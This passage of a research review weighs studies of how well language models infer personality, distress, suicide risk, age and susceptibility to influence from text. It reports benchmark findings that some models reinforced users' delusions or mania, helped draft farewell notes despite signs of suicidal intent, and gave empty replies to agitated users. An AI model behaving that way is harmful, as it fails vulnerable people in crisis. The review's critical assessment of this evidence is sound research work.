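Of two other studies, one found higher accuracy than Peters and Matz and the other found lower. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) applied GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to the Facebook activity of 1,214 mostly young Italians. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each of 33 people. The table gives uncorrected correlations with self-ratings. The figures for Marengo and colleagues combine two models and two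 years of posts, and those for Zhu and colleagues come from GPT-4.1 Mini, their best model.

| | Peters and Matz, GPT-4 | Marengo and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Matšenas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Facebook posts | Facebook posts | Interviews about recent events | Conversations about traits |
| People | 1,000 | 1,214 | 518 | 33 |
| Questions in the questionnaire | 100 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
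| Openness | .33 | .20 | .02 | .46 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .17 | .25 | .42 |
| Extraversion | .32 | .23 | .04 | .58 |
| Agreeableness | .32 | .14 | .13 | .38 |
| Neuroticism | .29 | .13 | .07 | .44 |

The estimates in the last column are much less certain than the others. With 33 people, the 95% confidence interval for the agreeableness estimate of .38 runs from about .04 to .64.

### Why the studies disagree

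More text improves accuracy up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues cut the interviews to the first 100 words, most correlations fell below .06. Correlations were highest at 1,000 words and no better with the full transcripts, which averaged almost 3,000. Peters and Matz found that the models reached most of their accuracy well before the 200th post. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, which describes a chatbot that interviews job applicants, also reports less accurate scoring when answers are short and lack detail. But length can't explain why the average correlation was about .10 for the full interviews and .31 for the Facebook posts, because the interviews were nearly as long as the sets of posts.

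The way the researchers prepared the transcripts looks more suspicious. Before scoring, they deleted punctuation and very common words. Standard lists of these words include "I", "not" and "very", so "I am not very organised" could have reached the model as "organised". But the same group later repeated the test with GPT-5 Mini on transcripts that kept their conversational form and the interviewer's questions. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of .16 for conscientiousness and at most .10 for any other trait. The deletions therefore probably did little harm, or the interviews held little that the model could use anyway.

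The topic of conversation seems to matter more. Peters, Cerf and Matz provide the best evidence, because they assigned people to chatbots at random and kept the model and questionnaire the same. Changing only the chatbot's instructions nearly quadrupled the correlation. Matšenas and colleagues also chose topics related to the traits, asking, for example, whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after a long and exhausting day.

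A question like that is close to a questionnaire item. People who answer it describe their own extraversion, and the model mostly has to turn the description into a number. The higher correlations in these studies are real, but they are weaker evidence of what a model can infer from things people write for other reasons. The plain assistant's figure of .117 is more relevant to that kind of inference.

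The interviews on coping asked for detail about particular events, and the models tended to treat those events as typical. One student described a week of sorority recruitment, full of group activities and friends. GPT-5 Mini rated her extraversion 4.5 out of 5, while she had rated it 2.0. The model gave this score even though its written explanation included the caveats that recruitment week strongly shaped her behaviour and that the scores were provisional. In Funder's terms, the behaviour was easy to detect but not very relevant to the trait.

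Wright and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation neatly, since nobody steered their participants towards personality either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the freedom to talk about anything explains part of the difference. People who choose their own subject may reveal what usually occupies them, whereas a firefighter asked about a frightening incident will describe a fire. This is plausible but untested, and a proper test would have the same people record free thoughts and answer the interview questions, with one questionnaire for both. Chance may also explain part of the difference. If Wright and colleagues' samples were equal in size, each would have 80 people, and a correlation of .40 would have a 95% confidence interval of about .20 to .57.

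The traits that models infer best vary from study to study. Extraversion ranked first in the Italian posts and in the 33 conversations, but nearly last in the interviews, where conscientiousness ranked first. Marengo and colleagues, who got their highest correlations for extraversion and then openness, connect this order with earlier research on how visible traits are to strangers. Visibility probably depends on the setting as much as on the trait, because a Facebook page displays someone's social life and an account of living with multiple sclerosis may not.

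Newer models were not much more accurate than older ones in these studies. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was small, and GPT-5 Mini did slightly worse on the interviews than GPT-4.1 Mini. The best models available in late 2026 are stronger than all of these and may make better use of faint cues, but they are still limited to the cues a text contains.

### Short questionnaires and the correction for them

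Every measure contains some random error, and a short questionnaire usually contains more. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero, so a model may look worse than it is because of the test it has to match. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if neither measure had random error:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the model's scores)

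Suppose a study finds r = .29, with a reliability of .80 for the questionnaire and .90 for the model's scores. The corrected correlation is .29 / √(.80 × .90) = .29 / .849, or about .34. This is a fairer estimate of how closely the model's scores are related to the trait, but the correction doesn't make any judgement more accurate. An employer would still be using the uncorrected scores, which have a 59% chance of putting an applicant on the correct side of the median.

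In the interview sample, the BFI-10 scales had reliabilities between .43 for openness and .69 for conscientiousness, estimated from how well the two questions for each trait agreed. Even a perfect judge of openness could therefore have reached a correlation of only about .66, the square root of .43. Correcting for this unreliability raises GPT-4.1 Mini's correlation only from .25 to .30 for conscientiousness and from .02 to .03 for openness. The short questionnaire lowered the correlations somewhat, but it can't account for those near zero.

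Correlations corrected for measurement error are easy to confuse with uncorrected ones. Marengo and colleagues' abstract gives correlations from .18 to .31, which are corrected for error in their ten-question test. The uncorrected ones range from .13 to .23. For openness, their uncorrected correlation was .20, compared with an uncorrected .33 in Peters and Matz's study. Using their corrected figure of .31 instead would make the two studies' results look nearly the same.

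### Averaging and agreement between models

Averaging several ratings removes some of the random error in models' scores. Wright and colleagues got their best agreement with self-ratings by averaging across models. Marengo and colleagues, who examined repetition, time and agreement between models most closely, found smaller gains.

Each model rated every user ten times, separately for each of the two years before the user took the personality test. Gemini's ratings varied little between runs, with intraclass correlations from .90 to .98. GPT-4o's varied more, with correlations from .64 to .89, but averages over ten runs were highly reliable for both models.

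When both models read the same year's posts, their scores correlated at .53 to .78, depending on the trait. The scores were less stable from one year to the next. When the two models' scores were averaged, the correlation between consecutive years ranged from .44 for conscientiousness to .60 for openness. A trait should change little in a year, so much of the difference between years probably came from what people happened to post.

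For extraversion, the two models' scores correlated at .83 with each other after averaging both years of posts, but the combined score correlated at only .23 with the Facebook users' self-ratings. A single model's scores from one year of posts had already correlated with the self-ratings at .18 to .21. The models evidently judged extraversion in similar ways, but their judgments were only loosely related to how extraverted the users thought they were. Averaging can't remove an error that all the ratings share, and a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right because both may make the same error.

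Asking models to reason before giving a score can reduce even this agreement between them. On the interviews, the intraclass correlation between three models was .54 to .76 when they gave only trait scores, and .11 to .34 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first. The reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy.

### Training on labelled interviews

Fine-tuning produced by far the largest improvement on the interviews. In their later study, Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 Mini on about four-fifths of the transcripts and the speakers' questionnaire scores, then tested it on the rest. Over two training runs, its predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at .69 and .72 for conscientiousness, .63 both times for agreeableness, .42 and .40 for neuroticism, and .39 and .17 for extraversion. The correlation for openness was slightly negative in both runs, although a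 fine-tuned version of the much smaller RoBERTa reached about .25.

These figures suggest that the interviews contained information about the questionnaire scores that prompted models did not use. By the median formula, a correlation of .72 would put about 76% of people on the correct side of the median. But a correlation of .72 is surprisingly high. Correcting it for the questionnaire's unreliability gives about .86, and in Peters and Matz's small sample even friends' ratings correlated with self-ratings at no more than .38 on any trait.

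Another possible explanation is that the model recognised which group each speaker belonged to. The transcripts came from five separate studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and what someone says soon shows which group they are in. If the groups' average scores differed, a trained model could do well by predicting a typical firefighter's score for every firefighter, without learning how firefighters differ from one another.

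Another of the study's results would fit this, since recognising five groups takes few examples. A simpler system, which ran a regression on numerical summaries of the transcripts, reached a correlation of .58 for conscientiousness when trained on 82 people but .48 when trained on all 414. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest that the drop came from a regression setting they had not tuned. They also split the data into training and test sets only once, with about 104 people in the test set. Training on four of the groups and testing on the fifth would show how much of the .72 reflects personality.

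### Prompts that favour a yes

Adding a fuller description of a trait to the prompt might improve a model's ratings without training. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* with yes-or-no judgements of whether student essays, Facebook posts and Reddit posts show a trait. Their short prompt only named the trait, while the long one added a definition, a list of typical characteristics, and adjectives for high and low scorers.

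With the short prompt, a small model called Phi-3 failed to give a clear yes or no for about 80% of the essays. The long prompt nearly eliminated this problem, but it also made the models more likely to answer yes, so sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Usually this just replaced missed cases with false positives. But when Mistral, another small model, judged agreeableness on Facebook, the shift offset an existing lean towards no and gave the most balanced result in the study.

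The wording of the long prompt may be partly responsible, because it listed characteristics that should lead to a yes but none that should lead to a no. GPT-4 received only the short prompt, so the finding applies only to the four small open models. Models don't always lean towards high scores. In Peters and Matz's study, both models rated people lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness than the people rated themselves.

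Only 13 of 135 combinations of model, prompt, trait and type of text had an F1 of at least .5 for both the yes and the no answers. Coin tosses would reach that score if half the people had the trait. Asking a model for extra output can also make its scores worse. Piastra and Catellani (2025) had GPT-4 state its confidence along with its scores in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, the confidence was unreliable and the scores got worse.

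### Why Myers-Briggs results look better

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator sorts people into 16 types, each with a four-letter name such as INTJ. It is popular, but many psychologists doubt its validity. Some models have appeared to predict these types more accurately than they predict Big Five traits. *AI’s personality-reading powers aren’t always what they seem, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study by David Saeteros and colleagues at the University of Barcelona that explains why.

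The researchers fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on posts from an online personality forum whose users had reported their own types. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. The models relied heavily on the names of the types, and forum users often mention their own type, so the posts often contained the answer. When the researchers removed or masked these mentions, accuracy dropped sharply, and many of the remaining influential words had nothing to do with personality theory. The original accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the models would do with someone who had never mentioned a type.

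On a collection of student essays with Big Five labels, the models were moderately accurate and used more sensible cues. They treated "music" as a sign of openness, and "family" and "hate" as signs of agreeableness. The link between "hate" and agreeableness made sense once the researchers read the word in context. One student had used it to express consideration, writing "I hate it when my parents have to put up money for me".

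Even there, many of the influential words came from college life, so models trained on them may do worse with people who aren't students. "Sorority", for example, counted towards extraversion. That may be right on average, but the same kind of cue misled GPT-5 Mini about the student in recruitment week.

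## How well models recognise distress, suicide risk and young age

Chatbot providers already act on judgements that a user is in distress, at risk of suicide or under 18. Each judgement has a different reference standard. Studies of distress mostly use self-reports or clinicians' interviews. Studies of suicide risk often use a clinician's grading of a text, because suicide is too rare and too hard to predict for most studies to wait for the outcome. Age has the simplest standard, a date of birth, but OpenAI has published little about how well ChatGPT infers users' ages.

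### Distress in spoken diaries

Some of the best recent evidence on distress comes from short spoken diaries. For *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 adults aged 18 to 40 to record a one-minute video about the most significant event of each day for two or three weeks. The average participant recorded 15 videos of about 120 words each. Six commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored every transcript zero-shot from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the six scores.

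The models scored five kinds of psychological problem. Negative affectivity, a tendency towards worry, sadness and other painful emotions, is the closest to distress. The others were detachment, disinhibition, antagonism and anankastia (a rigid, over-controlled way of living). The reference standard was an 81-question survey that participants filled in at the end of each day.

The study separated lasting differences between people from changes within one person by splitting every score into two parts:

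score on one day = the person's usual level + that day's departure from it

If a man's usual level is 40 and he scores 55 today, his departure is +15. One correlation compares usual levels across people, and another compares departures across days. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second, for example by recognising an anxious man from the way he talks and giving him the same high score every day.

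For usual levels, the models' scores correlated with the self-reports at .42 on average, with a range of .32 to .61. For daily departures, the average was .28 and the range .20 to .43. Negative affectivity had the highest correlation in both cases. By the median formula from the previous section, a correlation of .61 gives about a 71% chance of correctly telling whether someone is more distressed than the median person. A correlation of .43 gives about a 64% chance of correctly telling whether today is worse than usual for that person. A chatbot reading a single message has to make the second, harder judgment, usually without two weeks of diaries for comparison.

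Ringwald and colleagues compare their average correlation of .42 with earlier research, in which people's reports of their own problems correlated at .43 to .45 with reports by others, such as relatives, friends and clinicians. They conclude that the models did about as well as people who know the person. However, the earlier studies used different participants and questionnaires, and the .42 is an average across five kinds of problem, not just distress.

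The clinical interviews are a stronger check because they don't depend on the daily survey. Doctoral trainees in clinical psychology interviewed the participants at the start of the study. The models' scores for negative affectivity correlated at .54 with the interviewers' ratings of the same tendency, and at .60 with the number of symptoms of depression and anxiety-related disorders. The models' scores for antagonism and anankastia did not correlate significantly with the interviewers' ratings of the same problems, but neither did people's own daily reports.

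The models also rated people as less antagonistic than people rated themselves in the survey. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't mention their hostile or immoral behaviour when they describe their day, but admit to it when asked. In Funder's terms, the behaviour never becomes available to the judge.

The same researchers had already scored these diaries for Big Five traits, so their good results on personality and on distress come partly from the same speakers. All of the speakers used English, and none was in treatment for a psychotic disorder. What people are asked to talk or write about probably also affects accuracy. Other researchers trained a model on people's descriptions of their depressive symptoms, and its scores correlated at .83 with self-reports, but such descriptions are already close to questionnaire answers.

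### Depression in social media posts

Research on social media can draw on far more text, but the labels often describe a post rather than the health of the person who wrote it. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (Gulino and Petrucci, 2026) tested nine open models on about 6,000 Reddit posts that annotators had labelled for eight emotions linked to depression, such as sadness, hopelessness and worthlessness. The best of them, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, had an F1 of .75 over all the labels together and .70 when every emotion counted equally. BART, an older model trained on labelled posts from the same collection, scored higher, at .80 and .76.

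These figures measure agreement about the emotions in a post. The study converts those emotions into a depression severity score, with 3 points for suicidal intent, 2 each for hopelessness and worthlessness, and 1 each for anger, sadness, loneliness, emptiness and trouble thinking clearly. A total of 7 or more counts as severe depression. The study bases its thresholds on those of two standard depression questionnaires, but does not compare its scores with anyone's answers to either.

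Suppose a woman writes, a week after her husband's funeral, that she feels sad, empty, lonely, angry and hopeless and can't think straight. Her post gets 2 points for hopelessness and 1 for each of the other five symptoms, and with a total of 7 the system classes her as severely depressed. A clinician would want to know much more, starting with how long she has felt this way. A man with severe depression who posts a question about his broken laptop would get 0 because his post mentions no symptoms.

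Gulino and Petrucci then applied the score to 469,692 posts from four Reddit forums. About 43% of the posts in the depression forum scored 7 or more, compared with about 3% in the anxiety forum. They take this difference, and the frequency of suicidal intent among the highest-scoring posts, as evidence that the score works. The frequency of suicidal intent is weak support, because suicidal intent itself adds 3 points to the score. The difference between the forums shows that the score reflects what a forum is about, which is useful for following trends across communities but doesn't validate a judgement about one member. Gulino and Petrucci offer the system to support monitoring and triage, not to replace clinical assessment.

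### Grading suicide risk

Clinicians who assess suicide risk combine what a person says with the person's circumstances and history. Earlier attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors, but most AI systems have no access to that history, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Even clinicians who know the history can't predict with any certainty who will attempt suicide. Many structure their questions with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which runs from a wish to be dead through planning to an attempt. A grade on such a scale is better understood as a judgement of how urgently someone needs help than as a forecast.

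*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested whether models can recover a psychiatrist's grades from text. The psychiatrist, co-author Jungjin Kim, graded 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in suicidal crisis.

| Level | What the post contains | Number of posts | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide without a sign of personal risk, such as worry about a friend | 127 | Making help resources available |
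| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, but no plan | 54 | Direct engagement, a safety plan and follow-up |
| Behavior | Thoughts about a method, access to means, or urgency | 123 | Prompt evaluation and less access to means |
| Attempt | A past or present attempt, a farewell or an immediate plan | 212 | Emergency care |

The researchers first tried OpenAI's moderation tool, which software developers use to flag content that breaks a policy. It gives each text several self-harm scores, which the researchers combined and divided into four levels. They then gave language models a short prompt, written by Kim, that defined the levels and explained how they differ. The counts in the next table are calculated from the study's published rates. Macro-F1 covers all four levels, while high-risk F1 measures only how well a system separates the two upper levels from the two lower ones.

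| | Exact level | One level off | Two or three levels off | Macro-F1 | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 255 | 186 | 75 | .395 | .860 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 305 | 153 | 58 | .562 | .836 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 255 | 224 | 37 | .498 | .855 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to choose the higher level when unsure | 274 | 194 | 48 | .526 | .818 |

The prompted models were better than the moderation tool at telling the four levels apart, but no better at separating high risk from low. The high-risk scores overstate performance because 335 of the 516 posts were high-risk, and a program that called every post high-risk would have a high-risk F1 of .787. GPT-4o, with the same clinical prompt, scored .724. If its high-risk labels were right at least as often as random labels would be, it graded at least about 60 of the high-risk posts as low-risk.

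Errors of one level can have very different consequences. The moderation tool rated 69 of the 123 Behavior posts as Attempt. With this kind of error, people get more help than they need, and if it happens often, human reviewers may start to ignore the alerts. Rating a Behavior post as Ideation misses a crisis, because someone who has the means at hand gets a follow-up appointment instead of a prompt evaluation. An Attempt post rated as Behavior still leads to a prompt evaluation, though perhaps not a fast enough one. Anyone choosing a system therefore needs to know how many Behavior and Attempt posts it rates as Ideation or lower, which they can't work out from a count of one-level errors.

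Every system did worst on the ideation level, where none had an F1 above about .32. This was partly because there were only 54 such posts and partly because a passive wish to be dead is hard to tell from general misery without knowing more about the person.

Kim wrote the definitions, the prompt and all the labels, so a prompted model may score well by agreeing with one psychiatrist. He wrote the definitions and the prompt before grading any posts, which helps a little. Two other psychiatrists graded 20 of the posts with the same definitions and never differed from him by more than one level, but 20 posts are too few to rule out this problem. The comparison also disadvantages the moderation tool, which OpenAI built to flag content and not to grade risk. Every post came from a suicide forum, so the results don't show how many false alarms either approach would raise among ordinary messages.

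A second test used 405 single sentences written by a clinician, some as harmless as "My shoes are tied." On these, the moderation tool's high-risk F1 fell to between .40 and .43, while the prompted models scored between .84 and .93. But short, clear sentences are much easier to grade than long posts by people in distress. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before it answered raised its share of exact grades from 72% to 77% on the sentences, but lowered it from 59% to 45% on the Reddit posts.

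Krishnan and colleagues argue that a clear clinical definition matters more than a larger model. A study by Kalinich and colleagues, also from 2026, might seem to contradict this. According to Krishnan and colleagues' summary, it tested 127 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on three sets of artificial examples reviewed by psychiatrists. One task was to detect suicidal thoughts. Newer models, larger models and models with general training in following instructions did better, while extra training on mental health, medicine or safety gave no reliable advantage. In Gulino and Petrucci's results, too, a version of the small model Mistral adapted for psychology had a lower F1 than the ordinary version (.69 against .74). It found more of the emotions in the Reddit posts but also reported many more that weren't there.

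The two findings are compatible. Kalinich and colleagues kept the prompt the same and compared models of 270 million to 70 billion parameters, the smallest of which may be unable to do the task. Krishnan and colleagues' models could all do it to some extent, so the definition could affect their results more. The tasks also differ. A yes-or-no test for suicidal thoughts counts both a passive wish to be dead and a detailed plan as "yes", so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell them apart.

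Krishnan and colleagues note that since January 2026, a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods and to direct users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A model may recognise a crisis and still respond badly, so some researchers score the two separately. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) used more than 2,000 user messages to test whether three models could identify which of six kinds of crisis a message contained. It also rated the models' replies on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate.

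*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI company Scale AI, took the same approach with 25 recent models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, so recognition is judged against the crisis the writer put into the conversation. They also agreed on a list of what a good reply should do in each conversation, 6,901 items in all. A panel of three language models then checked the replies against these lists, and it agreed well with clinicians on a sample of 75 conversations.

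The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying the crisis, weighted by importance, and 94.5% of those for avoiding harmful content. It met 70.3% of the criteria for pointing to practical help but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. The most widely reported finding is about the 36,337 scored conversations in which the models met every identification criterion. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), they missed at least one item of practical help that the clinicians had specified.

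In that figure, a reply that named a general helpline still counted as a failure if it left out the particular service or safety step that the clinicians wanted. This is easy to miss in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), which introduces the research by saying that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the failures, they found that 94.5% offered some route to human help during the conversation and 82% did so in the last reply. The other 5.5% offered none. If those 200 are typical, models that recognised a crisis offered no route to human help in about 2% of conversations (0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 0.019). Most of the failures were therefore incomplete or generic advice, which can still matter a great deal to someone in danger.

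The judges saw only what a model wrote, so they could score only the recognition it expressed. The clinicians agreed with one another less about identification than about any other part of a reply, mainly because they differed on whether a reply has to name the distress or can show understanding through how it responds. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the identification criteria, but it checked other models' replies accurately enough to serve on the panel of judges. Its low score may be due more to how it tends to reply than to an inability to detect distress.

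Rein and colleagues also tested whether models leave out help because they can't tell what a good reply contains. They showed each of 22 models pairs of replies, its own and one that met a criterion it had missed. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could pick out the better reply once it knew the criterion but did not prefer that reply without it. For only 4%, the model could not tell the two apart. In 39% of their explanations about practical help, the models defended the omission. They may sometimes have been right, since not every sad message calls for a crisis line. The benchmark can't show whether the clinicians or the models judged the need for help better.

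Models met a similar share of the weighted criteria whether the user was planning self-harm (70.0%) or already carrying it out (71.9%). One company's service returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34% of conversations in which the user grew more agitated, but in under 1% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counts every refusal as safe would give these empty replies full marks.

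All these conversations were simulated in English, with American crisis services in mind, and longer replies tend to score higher. A larger test by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, nevertheless found a similar pattern. In August 2026, it published results for 77 model versions from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other models of its generation.

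The remaining problems often arose when users showed distress within a practical task. Models would help with a story about suicide even when the details suggested it was about the user, and they sometimes helped with a farewell note. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, attributes this to weak detection. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in separate tests by the company Mpathic, models handled open statements of suicide risk better than signs of an eating disorder, which a user might present as discipline or fitness.

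But a model that helps with the farewell note may have detected the distress and treated the request as a writing task anyway. The reply alone doesn't show whether it did. Reading out the model's internal representation of the user, as Holmov and colleagues did for emotional state and intent, might show this. If the model already detects the distress, better detection won't help.

### Predicting age

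In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. A prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up.

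These signals are only indirect evidence of age. A night nurse with a new account who often asks about school subjects to help her children with homework might look like a teenager. A sixteen-year-old with an old account who uses ChatGPT to run a small online shop might look like an adult. When the system has too little information or isn't confident, it applies the stricter settings, so OpenAI has chosen to misclassify more adults in order to miss fewer teenagers.

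The only published error rate found for the system concerns minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says the system classed about 12% of minors as adults "at times". This miss rate means a sensitivity of 88%. The article also reports about 100 million weekly users under 18. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults. The article doesn't explain how OpenAI established users' real ages, which is difficult because the teenagers the system most needs to catch are those who lie about their age at sign-up.

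OpenAI's launch announcement and its current help page give no error rate for minors or for adults. Without the rate for adults, nobody outside the company can work out how many accounts under teen restrictions belong to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly placed in the teen version and objected to having to give more personal information to leave it.

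An adult can appeal through the account settings, which lead to an age check by an outside company, Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. An appeal by selfie may therefore replace one age estimate with another. After a successful check, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and stops predicting the user's age.

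Wrongly treating a teenager as an adult is harder to correct than wrongly treating an adult as a teenager. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that when the system makes this mistake, only the teenager, not a parent, can verify their age. Many teenagers in the adult version have a reason to keep quiet, while adults in the teen version have a reason to complain, so complaints will make the system look stricter than it is.

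Predictions of a user's age began to matter more in August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version enrols every user it detects as under 18, and that it avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

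ChatGPT's alerts to parents depend on the system judging danger as well as age. In October, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) described tests by Common Sense Media, an organisation that campaigns on children's use of media. Testers posed as teenagers on new accounts linked to a parent and talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. The system may have missed the danger, or detected it but scored it below the threshold for an alert. The tests show that explicit statements over a long conversation don't always trigger an alert, but a few staged conversations can't show how often real crises go unreported.

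## Whether models can tell who is easily influenced

Susceptibility has no reference standard as simple as a date of birth, because the effect of an influence on one person, i, is a difference between two outcomes:

effectᵢ = Yᵢ(with the influence) − Yᵢ(without it)

Y can be a donation, a vote or a rating of agreement. As with the sleepless writer and the stranger's offer, only one of the two outcomes, with or without the influence, happens. Measuring a person before and after the influence helps, but their answer may change for other reasons in between, or because they were asked twice.

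### Average and individual effects

Suppose that a charity sends out an appeal, and that someone could somehow see both outcomes for four people.

| Person | Gives without the appeal | Gives with the appeal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $0 | $8 | +$8 |
| Ben | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Carla | $4 | $4 | $0 |
| Dev | $6 | $2 | −$4 |
| Average | $5 | $6 | +$1 |

The average effect is $1, although no one's donation changes by $1. Ben would have given $10 anyway, but he would look like the easiest person to influence because he gives the most after reading the appeal. Ana is the only one the appeal persuades, and Dev gives less because of it.

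No experiment, however large, can recover the last column. If the charity sent the appeal to a random half of a million people like these four, it would learn that people give $2, $4, $8 or $10 with the appeal and $0, $4, $6 or $10 without it. It would see exactly the same amounts if the appeal put nobody off and only raised the $0 gifts to $2 and the $6 gifts to $8.

Researchers can still compare groups. A model could first label people as easy or hard to influence, and the researchers could then send the appeal to a random half of each group. If the labels have any predictive value, the average effect should be larger among the people labelled easy to influence. That result would be good evidence that the labels are informative, but it wouldn't show whether Ana in particular is easy to influence.

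Someone can exploit a model's judgement of who is easily influenced only if the model infers a trait correctly, the trait goes with susceptibility, and a message based on the inference changes what the person does. At least for personality, models' inferences match people's self-ratings only loosely. GPT-4's scores from Facebook posts correlated with self-ratings at .31. Research on the other two conditions mostly uses people's own reports of their traits instead of a model's inferences.

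### What phishing profiles predict

Phishing emails, which imitate a bank or an employer to obtain passwords or money, can be used to test whether people's traits are associated with their susceptibility. In *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors*, Formisano, Gentile and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 1,086 people, most of them Italian. Each person filled in a questionnaire, then labelled ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent on a web page that looked like an ordinary mail program. The study did not involve a language model. On average, people caught 71.6% of the phishing emails.

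The share they caught correlated at .25 with age, .24 with years of work experience and .19 with knowledge of computers. None of the Big Five traits correlated with it more strongly than .08 in either direction. Self-reported impulsivity did not correlate significantly with the share caught, although impulsive people answered faster.

Correlations this weak would help a model very little. GPT-4's agreeableness scores for Facebook users correlated at .32 with the users' self-ratings, and agreeableness correlated at −.08 with phishing detection. If GPT-4's scores were related to detection only through agreeableness, they would correlate with it at about −.03 (.32 × −.08). By the median formula, a model using those scores would have a 51% chance of telling whether someone is better or worse than the median person at spotting phishing. Even with everyone's exact age, a model would have only about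 a 58% chance.

Formisano and colleagues also sorted people into two profiles, using one score that mainly reflected age and experience and another that reflected openness, extraversion and willingness to take risks. The "High-Risk" profile covered 71% of the sample. People in this group caught 68.8% of the phishing emails, compared with 78.3% for the "Aware" profile. If everyone received about the same number of phishing emails, the high-risk 71% accounted for about 78% of the misses. Because the high-risk label covers most people and barely changes the odds of a miss, it isn't very useful for predicting who will be fooled.

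Age may also have a different effect in other groups. The average participant was 31, and the older ones did better, probably in part because they had more work experience. But earlier research cited in the study found that old age makes people more vulnerable to phishing, especially when their cognitive abilities decline. A model that learned from this sample that older people are safer could badly misjudge an 80-year-old.

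The test also measures whether people recognize phishing, not whether it influences them. A person could catch every phishing email by calling all the emails fraudulent, and people who spot fakes in a quiet test may still click on one during a hectic morning at work.

### Changes with framing and topic

If susceptibility depends heavily on the situation, even a perfect description of someone's character won't reveal it. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) had 120 people complete twelve tasks with advice from an AI. Some advice was neutral, and some appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or altruism. The researchers combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into a vulnerability index from 0 to 1. It averaged .22 with neutral advice, .46 with appeals to altruism and .58 with appeals to authority. The researchers conclude that vulnerability is "not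 necessarily a fixed user characteristic".

That conclusion is plausible, but these averages can't establish it. An appeal to authority could raise everyone's score by the same amount, and the same people would still be the most susceptible. The researchers would need to show that different people were swayed by authority and by urgency.

The study's statistics are also inconsistent. It gives the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the index as .71 in one place and .90 in another. It reports an effect size for framing (partial eta squared) of .41, but its own test statistic implies about .19. The evidence is weak because of these discrepancies, the small sample, and the use of an index the researchers made up themselves.

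Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tracked people's beliefs more closely. GPT-5 argued with participants about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", and the participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. On average, the arguments changed participants' ratings more than discussing an unrelated topic changed those of a control group.

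The researchers then sorted 84 of the participants into two groups by how their ratings had moved. The ratings of 44 people barely changed, while those of the other 40 shifted a lot early in the conversation and then drifted partly back. The final change averaged .04 in the first group and .44 in the second, apparently as a fraction of the whole scale.

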